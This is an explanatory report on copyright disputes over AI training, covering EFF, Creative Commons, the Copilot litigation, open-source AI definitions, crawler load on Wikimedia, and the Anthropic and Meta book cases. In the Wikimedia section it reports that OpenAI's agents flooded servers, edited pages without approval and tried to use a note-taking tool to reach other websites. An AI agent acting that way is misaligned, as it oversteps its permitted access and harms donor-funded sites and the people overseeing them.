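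EFF (2026) replied that copyright law "punishes infringement, not competition", an argument it has also made in court filings. If authors could block new works merely for competing with theirs, publishers would control whole genres. EFF is right that one romance novelist can't sue another for writing romances, but no human rival could publish thousands of novels in a month. Neither side has much evidence yet about the effect on sales. Samuelson knew of no data that could show which romance writers had lost sales to AI.

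#### Why EFF opposes a licensing rule

EFF's economic argument would matter even if its reading of the law were wrong. In February 2025 EFF argued that requiring licenses for training would leave AI development to companies that own a large collection of works or can afford to license one. Developers train the largest models on billions of works, many copied from the open web, and nobody could find all the owners.

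Its first example was Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to train a legal search tool on summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, the database that dominates legal research along with LexisNexis. Westlaw refused to sell Ross a licence and sued, and the cost of the lawsuit drove Ross out of business. Its second example was Getty Images, a picture agency that asked a court to order the destruction of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Soon afterwards, Getty introduced an image generator trained on its own library.

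Both companies used copyright against a competitor, but neither example shows that most developers could not afford licences. According to EFF's own opening post in the same series, companies were already spending $2.5 billion on training data. That market shows that some licences can be bought, though mainly by companies as rich as Google and OpenAI.

Samuelson raised a related problem in Colorado. Companies that trained their models before a licensing rule took effect would have gotten their data for free, while every later competitor would have to pay. She also pointed out that graduate students at Berkeley train models on copyrighted works as part of their education. The AI companies have no incentive to ask judges to treat students and nonprofit researchers separately, so a broad ruling against the companies could also hurt those students and researchers.

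EFF has the same worry about science. Researchers who use computers to analyse large collections of articles have relied on fair use for a decade, and EFF cites studies finding more of this research in countries where copyright law protects it. But free data alone would not create much competition in AI, because a start-up would still have to pay for computers.

EFF also doubts that licence fees would reach artists. Cory Doctorow, a novelist who advises EFF, compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bully will take. EFF's evidence comes from music streaming. Google reportedly paid a single label more than $400 million, and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 per cent of the company, but artists rarely benefited from such shareholdings. The musicians' complaint against Universal and Warner fits EFF's prediction well. The prediction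 applies less well to freelance illustrators, because many of them own their pictures and could collect a fee directly.

#### What EFF wants instead

EFF concedes that creators have "a legitimate gripe" and that AI may put people out of work. It wants governments to deal with each harm directly, through stronger antitrust enforcement, privacy laws, worker protections and environmental rules. These would also help people who own no copyright, such as office workers. The legal scholars Parker and Goldenfein likewise wanted artists to make their demands as workers.

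The antitrust point has support outside EFF. In *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, Carrier and Slater (2025) argued that copyright's limits already help prevent monopoly, and that weakening those limits would probably strengthen the big technology companies.

EFF also defends generative AI as a means of expression for people who lack artistic training or expensive equipment. It often cites Nettrice Gaskins, who uses AI to make Afrofuturist art and sees this work as a continuation of remix traditions such as collage and hip hop. In EFF's view, limits on AI training would therefore hurt some artists as well as AI companies.

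### Creative Commons and its angry users

Creative Commons at first largely agreed with EFF. In February 2023, a month after the illustrators sued Stability AI and Midjourney, Creative Commons' *Fair Use* applied the four fair use factors to their claim.

It argued that the purposes differ, because artists make pictures for people to look at, while developers use them as data about how words relate to images. Many of the pictures were creative, which might count against the developers, but that factor rarely decides a case. Developers had to copy each picture whole, it said, but the finished model did not store it. The illustrators are still disputing in court whether the model stores their pictures.

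Creative Commons had the most difficulty with the fourth factor. It admitted that AI pictures might reduce artists' income, but argued that training data and art were separate markets and that the artists had not been selling training data. This argument was easier to defend before record labels and newspapers began licensing their catalogues to AI companies. Creative Commons also recommended looking for remedies outside the courts, such as letting artists opt out.

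Later that year, Creative Commons' *An Open Letter from Artists Using Generative AI* introduced an appeal to Congress from more than seventy artists. Some artists who used AI had received death threats, and Creative Commons wanted legislators to hear from them. Creative Commons repeated that training "generally constitutes fair use" in *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry*, a summary of its 2023 submission.

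#### Signals instead of licences

By 2025 Creative Commons was worried that AI training would lead people to stop sharing their work, and its licences could do little to prevent this. If a photographer lets anyone copy a picture on condition that they give credit, the condition binds only people who need the photographer's permission. If training is fair use, or a text and data mining exception covers it, AI developers need no permission and can ignore the condition, and some even read the licence as an invitation to train on the work.

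In June 2025, Creative Commons' *Introducing CC Signals* proposed a "preference signals framework". A photographer, or a museum with a large collection, would attach a machine-readable request to their material, which might ask AI developers to give credit or contribute something to the community that had produced it. Creative Commons meant the signals for people who wanted to keep sharing on certain terms, and it relied on developers to honor the requests voluntarily.

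Many users of its licences were furious. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a musician who had used the licences for almost two decades opened a discussion called *This is all so very wrong*. The musician compared the plan to sheep discussing how wolves should season their mutton, and asked for "a fence, not a recipe book". A Spanish Wikipedia editor said they would "rather see all my work disappear in a catastrophic fire" than give it to an AI company. A teacher who had been proud to recommend the licences wondered how to keep teaching them.

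Several people wanted a "No AI" licence, like the existing one that forbids commercial use, although one of them expected AI companies to ignore it too. Another suggested that Creative Commons consider a class action. Some people who had shared their work on principle for many years now wanted stronger control over it. The discussion can't show what most users thought, because angry people are more likely to post.

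Creative Commons answered that barriers could also keep out researchers and ordinary readers, and that other organisations were already putting them up. *Why CC Signals* (2025) acknowledged that many creators felt betrayed but insisted that "Copyright will not get us there". Creative Commons wanted something between "a free-for-all and an internet of paywalls".

#### From requests to conditions

Creative Commons eventually accepted the critics' main objection. In December 2025, Creative Commons (2025) announced a test that would give the signals some legal force, run with the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets. It was also working on RSL, a standard that lets rights holders publish machine-readable licensing terms. It wanted RSL to include payments or other contributions to whole communities, as well as deals with individual owners.

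Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026) reported "direct and consistent" feedback that signals without enforcement do not shift power. Creative Commons had considered rewriting its licences but decided against it. People rely on the licences' standard terms, which forbid authors from adding restrictions that go beyond copyright. It also thought the disagreement within the open movement might be "irreconcilable", because some members regarded any control over AI beyond copyright as a betrayal, while others thought it essential.

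Creative Commons decided to build separate tools, on the principle that "conditional access is better than no access". In early November 2026 it met with other open-knowledge organisations in Chicago to refine the first legal tool, and it plans to release a test version in early 2027.

Creative Commons has thus changed its methods much more than its view of copyright. Its principles for AI still include the statement that "expanding copyright is not the solution". But its new methods have distanced it from EFF.

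In 2025, EFF opposed preference signals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Creative Commons had designed its own signals to work with those standards. EFF objected that the proposals would give websites "veto power over fair uses like AI training and web search". It feared they would also obstruct accessibility tools and research into governments, and it says it helped defeat the most dangerous parts. Both groups think the law generally permits training. EFF wants to protect that freedom from new restrictions, while Creative Commons believes people will share less unless they can attach some conditions.

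### "Generate and Create" and the charge of switching sides

In 2024 the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose backers include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, launched a campaign called "Generate and Create" to keep unlicensed training legal. The campaign, which defended its sponsors' own business, argued that training was fair use and that generative AI "lowers barriers for producing art". The artists' letter that Creative Commons published in 2023 had made almost the same claim about lower barriers.

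The technology critic Paris Marx attacked this overlap in the newsletter Disconnect. Marx wrote that anti-copyright activists had fought film and music lobbyists on behalf of "the little guy" in the 2000s but had since "flipped". In Marx's view, their libertarian politics led them to defend some of the world's biggest and most exploitative companies.

EFF replies that it has applied one principle throughout. Rights holders objected to the photocopier, the video recorder and the search engine, and EFF thinks they are making the same mistake about AI. It also denies that a licensing rule would weaken the big technology companies.

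*ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, reverses Marx's accusation, arguing that publishers and other intermediaries are using artists to make an old campaign for stronger copyright look noble. The essay also accuses AI companies of taking creative work unethically and threatening artists' livelihoods. But it objects to copyright as a remedy because few artists can afford a long lawsuit, and intermediaries may keep whatever money the law brings in. Copyright would also do nothing for the poorly paid workers who label data for AI companies, although their labour goes into the models too.

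EFF has kept the same legal position on unlicensed copying, although different parties now benefit from it. It has defended such copying both when a mother posted a video of her child and when Meta trains a model. Libertarianism doesn't explain this position very well, because EFF wants stronger antitrust, privacy and labour laws.

Marx's argument about the practical effect is stronger. EFF wants new labour and privacy laws to accompany its reading of fair use, but a judge who accepts that reading can't pass those laws. AI companies could therefore immediately train on copyrighted material for free, while people who lose work to AI wait for a Congress that may never act. EFF would answer that licensing wouldn't save their jobs anyway. That may be true, but a court can at least help an illustrator get a licence fee.

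### Lost allies

Several speakers in Colorado had spent much of their careers defending fair use, and some described how lonely this had become. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge said that AI companies often made legal arguments she agreed with, but were "our worst enemies" as messengers. When she lobbies Congress for other causes, such as the right to repair a tractor, she decides whether to mention AI based on who she is talking to.

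Party politics made Rose's work more difficult. In May 2025 the Copyright Office published a report that endorsed the theory of market dilution, and the next day the Trump administration moved to fire the head of the office. Because the administration and the AI companies both supported fair use for training, Rose's colleagues feared that the whole doctrine was becoming "MAGA coded". Many progressives had come to think that supporting workers meant supporting strong copyright with few exceptions. News publishers told her they were fighting for survival and would use copyright regardless of the collateral damage.

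Many people who make fan works dislike generative AI, even though they depend on fair use to borrow other people's characters. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities and has long worked with the nonprofit behind the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, described a survey of about 2,600 of them by Mel Stanfill. In it, 85 per cent felt somewhat or extremely negative about generative AI, and they disliked text and image generators much more than captioning or translation. The survey measured feelings about AI, so some of these fans may still think that training is lawful.

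Fiesler's explanation is that fan communities have two strong rules of their own, to give credit and not to make money. AI companies break both, although fair use law doesn't require credit. If she is right, fans have not changed their beliefs, because they never approved of copying in general. The difference between their rules and the law hardly mattered until AI arrived. Fiesler's own recent survey is consistent with this. People were more likely to think of their online posts as labour or research data than as property, which suggests that copyright doesn't cover what they object to.

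Aram Sinnreich, whose Napster survey angered the record labels, still believes training is fair use. He has refused to claim money for his eligible books in the authors' settlement with Anthropic. When he told his literary agent that he might testify for AI companies, they argued for an hour. He thought her case rested on moral anger at the companies rather than evidence of harm. His view seems too dismissive, since people can object to an unfair use of their work before they lose any income from it.

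The free-culture movement had been losing young people well before ChatGPT. Around 2008, students at New York University asked Sinnreich to advise their free-culture group. His current students understand the old arguments but don't much care about them. He attributes this to streaming, which made music cheap and legal and left few students with a reason to resent the labels. Xiyin Tang added that the labels had stopped sending legal threats to students, and that her students now think of themselves as rights holders with something to sell online. By the time AI companies began to rely on fair use, fewer young people saw it as their cause.

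Tang has moved further from the old position than Rose or Sinnreich. She now considers fair use the wrong doctrine for AI training, because dozens of judges deciding case by case will never produce one answer for everybody. She prefers a compulsory licence, which lets developers use any work if they pay a set rate. Rose doubts that Congress can settle the matter before the Supreme Court does, and expects the Court to take at least a decade.

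Rose spent years fighting news publishers over "link taxes", proposals to make websites pay for linking to articles. She still dislikes those proposals, but she now has long discussions with the publishers about how to keep local newspapers alive without destroying fair use.

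## How open-source developers split over code, data and crawlers

Programmers had attached conditions to free sharing for decades before Creative Commons users asked for a "No AI" licence. Anyone may copy and change open-source code, but only on the terms its author chose. When generative AI arrived, programmers disagreed about whether those terms cover training. Some sued the makers of a coding assistant. Others build AI models and want to train them on almost anything. Volunteers who run open websites often worry less about copyright than about the cost of serving crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to download whole sites.

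### What open-source licences ask for in return

Open-source licences get their legal force from copyright, and their most common condition is attribution. Anyone who passes the code on must include a copy of the licence with the author's name and copyright notice. The GPL, one of the best-known licences, also requires a company that changes a GPL program and distributes the result to offer its own source code under the same licence. Programmers call this requirement copyleft, because it uses copyright to stop anyone from making the code private.

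If a camera maker copies a GPL-licensed routine for compressing pictures into its cameras' software, its customers should be able to get that software's source code. But if the company's programmer gets the same routine from an AI coding assistant, without the licence, the company may not know about this condition. Its customers then get no source code, and the routine's author gets no credit. A programmer can therefore think that record labels enforce copyright too harshly and still be angry about this, because the GPL relies on copyright to make companies share their code.

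GitHub Copilot caused more anger than any other coding assistant. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts more open-source software than any other service. It developed Copilot with OpenAI, which trained the underlying model on billions of lines of public code. GitHub sold Copilot by subscription. In *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022), the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends open-source licences, accused GitHub of an "unprecedented license violation" and asked it to stop claiming fair use.

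### The suit over GitHub Copilot

Two anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on 3 November 2022, and two more sued a week later. Their lawyers were Matthew Butterick, who is also a programmer, and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm. Butterick (2022) accused the companies of "open-source software piracy" and of violating eleven popular licences that require attribution. As far as he knew, the suit was the first American class action over how companies train AI systems and what those systems produce. He and the Saveri firm brought the illustrators' suit two months later, and sued OpenAI and Meta on behalf of several book authors in the summer of 2023.

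Unlike the illustrators, the programmers never claimed copyright infringement, as BakerHostetler's *The Copilot Litigation* points out. They argued that the licences were contracts and that the companies had broken them. They also invoked the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or the terms of a licence. The case has therefore not settled whether training on code is fair use.

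Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the suit in stages. In May 2023 he threw out several claims, including one for fraud, but kept the claims about broken licences and missing notices. In GitHub Copilot Litigation's *Case updates*, the programmers' lawyers called this a positive ruling. In January 2024 Tigar rejected some state-law claims because federal copyright law overrides them. That June he dismissed the claim about missing notices, finding that Copilot's output was not similar enough to the programmers' code. This left only two of the original 22 claims, both for breach of contract, according to *Judge Throws Out Majority of Claims in GitHub Copilot Lawsuit*.

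Tigar let the programmers appeal at once on whether Copilot's output had to be identical to their code. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, accepted that they faced a substantial risk of injury and were entitled to sue. But he held that Copilot creates new works that never had notices, rather than removing notices from existing copies.

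That is a natural reading of "remove", but it gives programmers little protection. A model that generates almost the same file without the author's name probably does not break the rule, though someone who deletes the name from a copied file may. The programmers had given the court examples of "essentially verbatim" output. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body that backed the companies, conceded in its *Doe v. Github* (2026) that close similarity can still be evidence that someone removed a notice and that AI-generated code can still infringe copyright. But a programmer who sued for infringement would have to overcome a fair use defence.

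The court also refused to consider an argument about the code used in training because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier, so another plaintiff could still try it. The two contract claims remain with Tigar, who had paused them during the appeal. Within a day, Anthropic cited the ruling against music publishers who accuse the company of removing copyright information, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports.

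#### Unusual allies

The appeal drew amicus briefs, which outsiders file to inform or persuade a court. *Doe 1 v. Github*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the Authors Guild, the book publishers' association and a news publishers' group as supporting the programmers. The Chamber of Progress and CCIA supported the companies. EFF and Public Knowledge also argued against the programmers' claim in a joint brief.

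EFF's Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the ruling a big win for "internet users and programmers", although programmers had brought the suit. EFF worried that a narrow rule against removing notices would become a new source of liability. CCIA warned that ordinary users could face claims too. If leaving out a credit were enough, the maker of a remix video could be liable even when the remix was fair use.

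The Software Freedom Conservancy shared the programmers' anger and thought they had many strong claims, but it asked them to adopt its principle that people who enforce open-source licences must never put money first. It warned that winning could still hurt open source if the court's remedy did not change GitHub's behaviour. A payment to each programmer, for instance, would do nothing for users who had lost access to source code. The musicians' union wants a share of what AI companies pay record labels, but a share of Copilot's revenue would not give defenders of copyleft what they want.

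These programmers could oppose Copilot without changing their minds about copyright, because they had always used it to enforce sharing. They gained publishers as allies because both groups now wanted to enforce conditions against the same companies.

### Does open-source AI need open data?

Another group of developers gives away AI models by publishing their weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and adapt the models. Many call these open-weight models "open source", though it was unclear what the term should mean for AI. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition for software, spent two years working on one for AI and published it on 28 October 2024.

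According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), the developer of an open source AI system must let people use, study, modify and share it, and must release its weights and the complete code used to train and run it. The developer does not have to release the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

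Cassel (2024) reported in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* that at least twenty organisations had endorsed the Open Source Initiative's definition, including Mozilla and the Linux company Suse. But Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy objected that the public could not reproduce a system without its training data. He thought the Initiative had made a basic mistake by requiring a definition that at least one existing AI system could meet.

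The Initiative instead began by asking what people need to modify a system. For ordinary software, they need the source code. But a programmer can adapt a finished AI model by training it further on new examples, without seeing the original data. This argument works well for changing a model but less well for studying it. Someone who wants to know why a model repeats a falsehood, or whether it learned from pirated books, may need the original data.

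The practical argument for leaving out the data depends on copyright. In *Training data access*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, one participant doubted that anyone could train a strong language model entirely on freely licensed material. If the definition required such data, there would be few open-source models except "toy examples" and research models of limited use. Releasing other data is legally risky because, even if a court decided that a developer may train on a novel, that would not entitle the developer to post the novel online for others to check.

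A critic in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* suggested a compromise. Developers would have to identify datasets that anyone can get, but not every work in them would need a free licence, at least for a while. Outsiders could then repeat the training, although they might need to rely on fair use.

Stefano Maffulli, then director of the Open Source Initiative, called its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* a "starting point", and BigDATAwire (2024) quoted him describing the process of reaching it as a difficult journey. Version 1.0 was still on the Initiative's website in August 2026, so the official definition of "open source" AI still includes models whose training data nobody outside the company that built them can see.

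Developers of open-weight models want much broader rights to train than the Copilot plaintiffs would allow, even though both groups speak for open source. The plaintiffs gave away code and want others to respect the conditions they attached to it. The model developers also give their work away, but they need other people's work to make it. EFF's warning that only rich companies could afford licences applies especially to small developers who earn nothing from downloads of their models. Many open-model developers also opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, so they are unlikely partners for AI safety advocates on either copyright or safety regulation.

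### Free content, expensive servers

Volunteers write Wikipedia and let anyone reuse it, including for profit, if they give credit and share changes on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit funded by donations, runs the servers. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (April 2025), Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos from them had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. Most of the growth came from programs collecting material for AI.

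Crawlers cost more to serve than people do. When many people read the same article, Wikimedia keeps a copy in a data centre near them. Crawlers also request obscure pages that nobody has opened for months, which Wikimedia has to fetch from its main data centres. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. Bot traffic also left less capacity for sudden demand from people. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that some of Wikimedia's connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for about an hour.

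Mueller and her colleagues summed up the problem as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". A volunteer editor replied that the Foundation was partly to blame. It offered Wikipedia's text as one large download, but for over a decade it had offered no such download of its 144 million images and other media files, so anyone who wanted them all had to crawl the site. Mueller answered that bots also crawled material available in bulk.

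The editor was also defending the "right to fork", the freedom to copy all of Wikipedia and start a rival. Wikimedia's principles protect this right whatever the copier's purpose. But its new rules for bots limited crawlers to 25 megabits per second when downloading media. At that speed, copying all 144 million files would take almost a year and a half, even if they averaged only one megabyte. The limit was meant for AI companies, but it could also stop volunteers from leaving with a copy of their own work.

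Smaller projects had the same trouble with fewer staff. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) gave the code-hosting platform SourceHut as an example. Some projects installed Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it loads a page. The puzzle takes almost no computing for one reader, but it adds up for a crawler that requests millions of pages. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found that bots disrupted many, but not all, museums and libraries with open collections, and that most noticed the bots only once their sites were in trouble.

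Wikimedia tightened its rules again in March 2026. About a third of the requests to its APIs, which programs use to request data, were from unidentified users. In *New global API rate limits*, Tweed (2026) announced low limits for these users and higher ones for those who identified themselves. Bots that the volunteer community had approved were exempt. Tweed directed companies with heavy demand to Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service.

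#### What AI companies buy from Wikimedia

In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as Enterprise customers. Google was already a customer. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) describes what they get, including hourly copies of Wikipedia in every language and a live stream of changes. Neither side disclosed the prices.

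In these deals, Wikimedia sells fast, reliable delivery of text that anyone may already copy, whereas the record labels sold Suno and Udio permission to use recordings they controlled. Wikimedia can therefore charge AI companies without asking for stronger copyright. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the case authors and newspapers brought against OpenAI, Wikimedia argued that training is fair use but that chatbots which fetch pages must follow the pages' licences.

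Wikimedia needs readers as well as money for servers. In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 per cent from a year earlier (statement reproduced in FlowingData, 2025). It blamed social media and AI answers that are often based on Wikipedia but save people a visit. The Foundation had just changed how it detects bots, and it did not show how much of the fall was due to AI. Still, even a modest decline matters because Wikipedia recruits editors and donors from among its readers.

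By October 2026 Wikimedia was also dealing with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation found OpenAI's agents had sent its servers millions of requests. The Foundation said the agents may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries to its database of facts timed out. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that agents had also edited pages without the community's approval, mostly in test areas, and tried to use a Wikimedia note-taking tool to reach other websites. Copyright offers little help because Wikimedia already lets people copy its content. The Foundation needs AI companies to keep control of their agents, which AI safety advocates also want.

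## Pirate libraries and the companies that trained on them

Anyone may copy Wikipedia, so Wikimedia's dispute with AI companies is mostly about the load on its servers. Most books from the last few decades are still under copyright, and few rights holders give copies away. But by 2021, shadow libraries had put millions of these books online without permission, and a developer who wanted long, well-edited text could download a whole collection at once.

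### Readers who could not pay

Library Genesis, or LibGen, grew out of Russian collections of scientific books around 2008. The Kazakh programmer Alexandra Elbakyan started Sci-Hub, which offered journal articles, in 2011. Defenders of the two sites pointed out that a publisher might charge thirty dollars for an article that researchers had often written at public expense. A student whose university had no subscription could not read it.

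The defence was partly right. In a 2016 article for the magazine Science, the journalist John Bohannon analysed 28 million requests to Sci-Hub. He found heavy use in Iran, India and China, but also around American universities that already paid for subscriptions. Many people used the site because they had no other access, and others used it because it was easier.

AI companies could afford books, but they needed far more of them than any reader. A language model learns from billions of words, and developers came to think that training on books improved a model's writing more than training on most web pages. The pirate libraries that volunteers had built for students therefore became valuable to some of the richest companies in the world.

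### What Anthropic downloaded

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company collected pirated books. In early 2021 its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen. In July 2022 Anthropic added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi).

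Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from many places but preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became less keen, for legal reasons, to train on pirated books, but it kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

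To train a model, engineers copied selected books from this library, removed page numbers and other clutter, and converted the text into numbers that stand for short groups of characters. Software then searched the numbers for statistical patterns. Like the illustrators suing Stability AI, the authors argued that the finished model contained copies of their books, and Alsup assumed they were right. But Anthropic had put filters between the model and its customers, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone a copy of their work.

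### Why training was fair use and the pirated library was not

Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He compared the model to a reader who studies the classics and then writes something new. He reasoned that readers may have to pay for a book once, but not each time they remember it. The authors argued that Claude would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed that it would, but said that teaching schoolchildren to write well has the same effect. He also accepted that a market in training licences might develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to that market.

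He approved the scanning of printed books on the narrower ground that Anthropic had paid for each copy, replaced it with one digital file and shown the file to nobody outside the company. The Internet Archive had also scanned books it owned, but it lent the scans to readers and lost in court. A company that keeps its scans to itself is therefore in a better legal position than a library that lends them to the public. But free-culture groups had defended fair use largely because it gave people access. The ruling does little for authors' incomes either, because authors earn nothing when a company buys a used copy.

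Alsup treated the pirated files differently. Anthropic argued that it had copied everything to train models, but Alsup quoted the company's own lawyer, who had told him, "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose". He found that Anthropic had also built a permanent general library, because it kept books even after deciding never to train on them, and hundreds of engineers could use them. That library replaced copies the company could have bought.

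Alsup went further than the result required, doubting that a company could ever justify pirating a book on sale in shops, even if it trained on the book at once and then deleted it. Another judge could disagree, which matters to any developer that kept its pirated books only briefly.

The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* accused Alsup of skimming over market harm but welcomed his finding on piracy. The Authors Alliance also speaks for authors, and is a nonprofit that Pamela Samuelson helped to found for writers who want their work to circulate widely. Its *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) instead called Alsup's analysis of training "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

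### The 1.5 billion dollar settlement

Alsup scheduled a trial for December 2025 to decide what Anthropic owed for the piracy. In July he let the three authors represent nearly everyone whose registered books Anthropic had taken from LibGen or PiLiMi. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that suing over hundreds of thousands of books at once gave the authors leverage, since a suit over one pirated book would hardly cover its legal fees.

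American law increased the threat by letting copyright owners who register in time seek statutory damages without proving any lost sales. These damages normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list had 482,460 works, so the total could have ranged from about $362 million to more than $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case.

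The list is much shorter than the seven million files because many files were duplicates and many books did not qualify. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon number (ASIN), and its owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Some authors lost their share because their publisher had never registered the copyright. Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for this mistake.

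Every work on the list earns about $3,000, regardless of how many copies it sold. Authors and publishers filed claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of the list, while a typical class action attracts claims for around 10 per cent. For trade and university press books, the author and publisher each get half unless one of them shows that their contract sets a different split. Self-published authors, and authors whose rights have returned to them, keep the full amount.

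Textbooks have no standard split, so authors and publishers have to propose shares based on their contracts. Kim Pawlak, who heads the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, asked the court to recognise the burden this puts on authors facing publishers with more resources (Albanese, 2026, *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*). If the two sides can't agree, they are to take the dispute to a court-appointed neutral official, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

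Even so, book authors did better than the session musicians who are suing Universal and Warner. An author who earns royalties counts as a "beneficial" owner of the copyright, so authors were class members themselves and did not have to wait for publishers to share the money.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected complaints that the sum was too small because those complaints ignored the risks of a trial. She also awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they wanted. Two law firms that she left out of the fee award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

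The first payments, of $2,203.56 for each undisputed work, were due in the week of 23 November 2026. That is about 70 per cent of the total, which implies roughly $3,150 per work. The rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit, due within thirty days of its stock market listing that month.

#### What the money did not buy

The settlement pays for past piracy and gives Anthropic no licence to train on the books. Alsup had certified the class only for piracy, so his ruling on training binds only the three authors who sued. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. According to the slides for the Authors Guild's webinar *Anthropic Settlement* (2025), it has also certified that it trained no commercial model on them. Alsup had found that the company trained various models on parts of the pirated collections. Both statements can be true if those models never reached customers.

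Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are suing separately. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) describes the company's answer to one of them, Daniel Gilbert. Anthropic admitted its downloads included at least part of his book, but said it had stopped a training run in 2022 to remove the LibGen and PiLiMi books. It asked the court to declare its copying of his book fair use. If it wins, authors who left the settlement could receive less than those who accepted it.

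### Why Meta won

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta over its Llama models. The case concerned 666 books, according to PPC Land's *Court rules Meta used copyrighted books legally for AI training*. Meta first tried to license books from publishers, as Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case* reports, but then took them from shadow libraries without paying. After the main training, Meta trained Llama further to stop it from reproducing its source texts, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025).

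On 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits in the same court as Alsup, too found training highly transformative in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The authors claimed two kinds of harm. They said Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but the evidence showed that it could produce only tiny fragments. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to charge one.

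Chhabria thought the authors had overlooked a much better argument, market dilution. A model that learns from books can help one person quickly produce a huge number of competing books, and he expected authors to win many cases with this argument. Established writers might keep their readers, he wrote, but AI books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

Chhabria criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. Dorrell, in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, quotes Chhabria's view that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that can generate countless competing works. Alsup thought such competition was irrelevant even if it happened, whereas Chhabria thought it might be decisive. But the authors suing Meta had hardly mentioned it and had given him no meaningful evidence of it, so he ruled for Meta. He added that the authors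 had "made the wrong arguments" and that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general.

Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, made the same point about competition as EFF and told Dorrell that he doubted market harm would dominate later cases. Chhabria also didn't need his discussion of dilution to reach his result, so other judges are free to ignore it, though authors and AI companies have since argued about it at length in the case against OpenAI. Evidence of dilution will be hard to find, because new writers have no earlier sales from which to calculate a loss.

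Dilution threatens AI companies more than the piracy ruling does. A company can avoid Alsup's objection by buying a copy of each book, but dilution would count against it even if it had bought every book new.

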